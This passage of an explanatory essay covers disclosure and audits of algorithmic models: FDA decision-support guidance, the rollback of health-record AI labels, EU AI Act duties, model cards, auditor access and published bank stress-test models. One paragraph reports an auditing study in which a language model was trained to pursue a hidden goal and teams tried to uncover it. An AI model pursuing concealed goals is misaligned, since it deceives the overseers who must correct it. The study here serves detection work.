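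The FDA gives an example of inadequate disclosure. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its label describes its purpose, its intended patients and a training set of 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device because the maker has not made clear which facts it takes from the patient's record or which of them most influenced the recommendation. The maker has also given too little detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply elsewhere.

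Disclosure can't keep software for time-critical decisions from counting as a medical device, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revision moved this point from one legal criterion to another without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

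The exemption depends on clinicians using the information, but the experiments with clear models give some reason to doubt that they will catch errors with it. In its guidance, the FDA warns about automation bias, asks makers to put the most important information first, and says some makers may need to test whether users can work with what they see. It doesn't ask for a more direct test, which would be to plant faulty recommendations and count how many of them clinicians reject.

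### The label that US health software is about to lose

A second American rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, including many that the FDA doesn't review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programmes, so developers are under strong pressure to get it.

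Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These facts include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers could display this information directly or put it behind a link.

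ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all of these disclosure requirements effective 28 December, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination law.

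Many commenters disagreed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to the nutrition label on food. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. Some commenters argued that ONC had counted the wrong readers, because the label mainly served the teams that buy software and oversee its safety.

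This last objection is a good one. Even if 500 doctors ignore a label, the label is useful if one member of a purchasing committee reads it, notices that the developer tested the tool only on adults, and keeps the tool off the children's ward. But this only shows what committees could do. A count of the tools that hospitals rejected or restricted because of a label would be much better evidence, and would also address ONC's complaint about utility.

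A label can also mislead, because the developer supplies its contents. Epic's reported figures for its first sepsis score were much better than those the Michigan researchers measured. A doctor who read Epic's figures would have trusted the score more than it deserved. But a hospital willing to test the score on its own patients could have compared its results with those figures and found that the score performed worse than reported.

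Some duties will remain, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their obligations under customers' contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

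### What the EU will require, and when

The EU AI Act's disclosure duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to score people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, and select job applicants. Forecasts of ice cream demand or the weather would not normally qualify.

Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could affect its performance and the input data it needs. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, watch for abnormal behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Even with this information and these abilities, people may not notice a wrong output, which was Green's objection to relying on human oversight.

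An organisation that keeps its own records could still use the instructions to find drift or a biased model. Suppose the instructions list an accuracy of 90% for a credit model that predicts whether borrowers will miss a payment within three months. A bank checks 1,000 predictions and finds that 860 were right. If the stated accuracy held for this bank, it would expect about 900 to be right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5. The shortfall of 40 is more than four standard deviations, so the bank has good reason to investigate, whereas one loan officer's 20 cases would be too few to establish this.

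The articles were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the delay the most consequential change in the Omnibus. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. The articles will apply in 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

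### Labels that developers write by choice

Many developers publish model cards without being legally required to. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these in 2019 as short documents describing what a model is for, how well it performs for different groups and where it shouldn't be used. People often called ONC's 31 facts a model card, but those were a condition of certification.

When model cards are voluntary, developers can leave out whatever they find inconvenient or tedious. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which users most need to know when to doubt the model, were among those most often left blank. A careful buyer may at least take a blank section as a warning that nobody has tested the model for their purpose.

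### How much access does an auditor need?

Outside auditors usually have more time and technical skill than users, but a developer may only let them send inputs to the model and see its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

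Inputs and outputs aren't enough, partly because some faults are rare. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, an auditor who tries 1,000 random inputs has only about a 9.5% chance of triggering it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone who can read the code might find the faulty line without triggering the fault.

Access to a model's internals also lets an auditor search for bad outputs more efficiently. Suppose a neural network has 100 inputs and the auditor wants to know which small change would raise its forecast most. With black-box access, the auditor can run the original case and then change each input in turn, which takes 101 runs. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate the effects of all 100 changes at once, using about as much computation as a few runs. This calculation gives the gradient, which the auditor can follow towards an extreme forecast, recalculating it at each step.

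Documentation can reveal faults between components, such as the supermarket's conversion bug. If the new calendar's manual describes the uplift as a fraction and the model's manual describes it as a percentage, an auditor with both manuals could spot the mismatch before running anything.

Casper and colleagues base their case on existing research into AI systems and did not compare audits with different levels of access. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, made a small comparison of this kind. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Because only one team had this limited access, skill or luck could explain part of the difference, and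 the study tested whether teams could find a hidden goal rather than forecasting errors. Still, the result is what Casper and colleagues would predict.

Full access to a model doesn't always help people find its flaws, and they can sometimes find them without it. Adebayo and colleagues had full access to their image models, but the heatmaps they computed didn't reliably reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The Michigan researchers needed only the sepsis model's scores and patients' records to show that the model performed badly.

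### The trade-secret objection

Developers object that an auditor with the weights or the code could leak them to a competitor. Theft would be easy, since a model that took years to build may fit on a portable disk. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a connection that lets them run calculations on the weights without copying them, or in a secure room on the developer's premises, with a legal duty of confidentiality. Financial auditors already see commercial secrets on similar terms.

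These arrangements reduce the risk without removing it, and they cost money. They also let the developer choose a friendly auditor or limit what the auditor may publish. Cofone and Strandburg's warning about secrecy applies here too, because a firm that cites a trade secret may be protecting careless work.

Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, public authorities can see a high-risk system's documentation and the data its makers used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and the other material has proved insufficient. This protects secrets, but it could delay the discovery of a coding error that doesn't show up in the documents. US bank guidance, SR 26-2, leaves such checks to the bank that buys the model.

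### Publishing a list of models

British government departments publish lists of their business-critical models, meaning those whose failure could cause serious financial, legal or reputational harm. The practice goes back to the Macpherson review of 2013, which counted more than 500 such models across government. Macpherson suggested that each department's most senior official confirm that an up-to-date list is public.

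A typical entry gives little more than a model's name and purpose, which is too little to reveal a missing inflation adjustment. But an outsider could learn from it that the model exists and request the documentation under freedom-of-information law. A list could also expose the use of a model outside its range. If the transport department had listed the GDP Resilience Model in 2012 with its original purpose, a bidder who knew that it now determined the loans might have asked whether anyone had checked it for that use.

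### Publishing the model itself

The Federal Reserve has gone much further with its stress tests. Each year its models estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Banks with larger estimated losses need more capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. For a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, an error that adds $1 billion to its estimated losses can raise its capital requirement by about 0.5 percentage points.

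The Fed used to disclose only part of how these models worked. Hintze (2026) traces the change to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs complained that the opaque models produced volatile results. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) then invited the public to comment on the models and on planned changes to them. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, the Fed is keeping banks' current capital buffers through 2027, when it may recalculate them with models that reflect the comments.

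Publishing the models lets many more people review them, and some have both the expertise and a strong motive to find errors. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, joined other trade groups in commenting on the proposal and the model documentation. Even before the proposal, banks could ask the Fed to reconsider their results. Goldman Sachs did so in 2024, and the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after reconsidering how it had treated some past expenses.

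But a bank has little reason to report an error that makes its requirement too low. Suppose the model contains ten errors that each raise estimated losses by $1 billion and ten that each lower them by the same amount, so the total is right. Banks report eight of the errors that raise the estimate, academics report one that lowers it, and the Fed corrects all nine. Two errors now raise the estimate and nine lower it, so it is $7 billion too low. The corrections have made the total less accurate, even though each was justified. To prevent this, reviewers with no stake in the result, or with the opposite stake, would have to look for errors as hard as the banks do.

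### Gaming a model and copying it

Banks may also change their behaviour once they know the model. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports a concern that banks could "game the result" to lower their capital requirements.

Suppose the model predicts losses of 3% on every business loan with a certain credit rating. In a recession, some of these loans would lose 1% and others 5%, and the riskier ones pay more interest. A bank that knows the model puts $10 billion into the riskier loans. The model still predicts losses of $300 million, but a recession would cost the bank $500 million. The 3% may have been accurate for the average loan before publication, but it becomes an error once banks use it to choose their loans. Owners who accepted only Zillow's most generous offers could have caused it similar losses.

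Keeping the model secret only partly protects against gaming. A large bank that takes the test repeatedly can compare its portfolio with its results and work out roughly how the model treats each type of loan. Academics can't do this without those results, so secrecy may exclude independent critics more effectively than it excludes banks. The Fed could reduce gaming by testing portfolios as they stood before it published that year's scenario, but banks could still adapt to a model that stays the same for years.

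A second danger is that banks copy the Fed's model and stop developing their own. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture". Suppose 20 banks each use a separate model with a 10% chance of missing a risk. On average two banks miss it, and if the models are independent, there is almost no chance that all 20 do. If all 20 use the Fed's model, and it also has a 10% chance of missing the risk, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every bank misses it.

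Neither calculation shows how often banks would do these things, but there is a relevant precedent. From 2002 an American regulator used a published stress-test model to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that stood behind much of the US mortgage market. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the regulator left the model unchanged for as long as the rule was in force and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. As a result, the model greatly underestimated the losses that came in the 2008 crisis. Publishing the model's specification did not lead the regulator to update it, and may even have made updating harder, since changing a published rule usually means another round of consultation.

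### Errors that outsiders found in disclosed material

Disclosure has sometimes led directly to the discovery of an error, as it did with the Uzbek figures in the retracted climate projection. It also exposed an error in economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth averaged −0.1% in rich countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and politicians cited their work to argue for cutting spending. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce the result from public data. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula left out five of the 20 countries.

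Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average as 2.2%. The mistake in the formula accounted for only about 0.3 points of the difference. Most of the rest came from Reinhart and Rogoff's choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries, which economists can dispute. The published paper had been available for three years by then. Its description of the method made Herndon suspicious, but he needed the working file to find the mistake.

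Records of what a system did can be as useful as a description of how it works. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a six-state pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the pilot's first three months Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors, without telling the public, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

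In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. So out of every 100 requests, people approved 22 of the 38 that the AI had not, or 58%. Those 22 approvals don't necessarily mean the AI made errors, because a cautious system might approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to people. An investigator would need to know how many of the 22 the AI had recommended refusing and how many it had left for people to decide.
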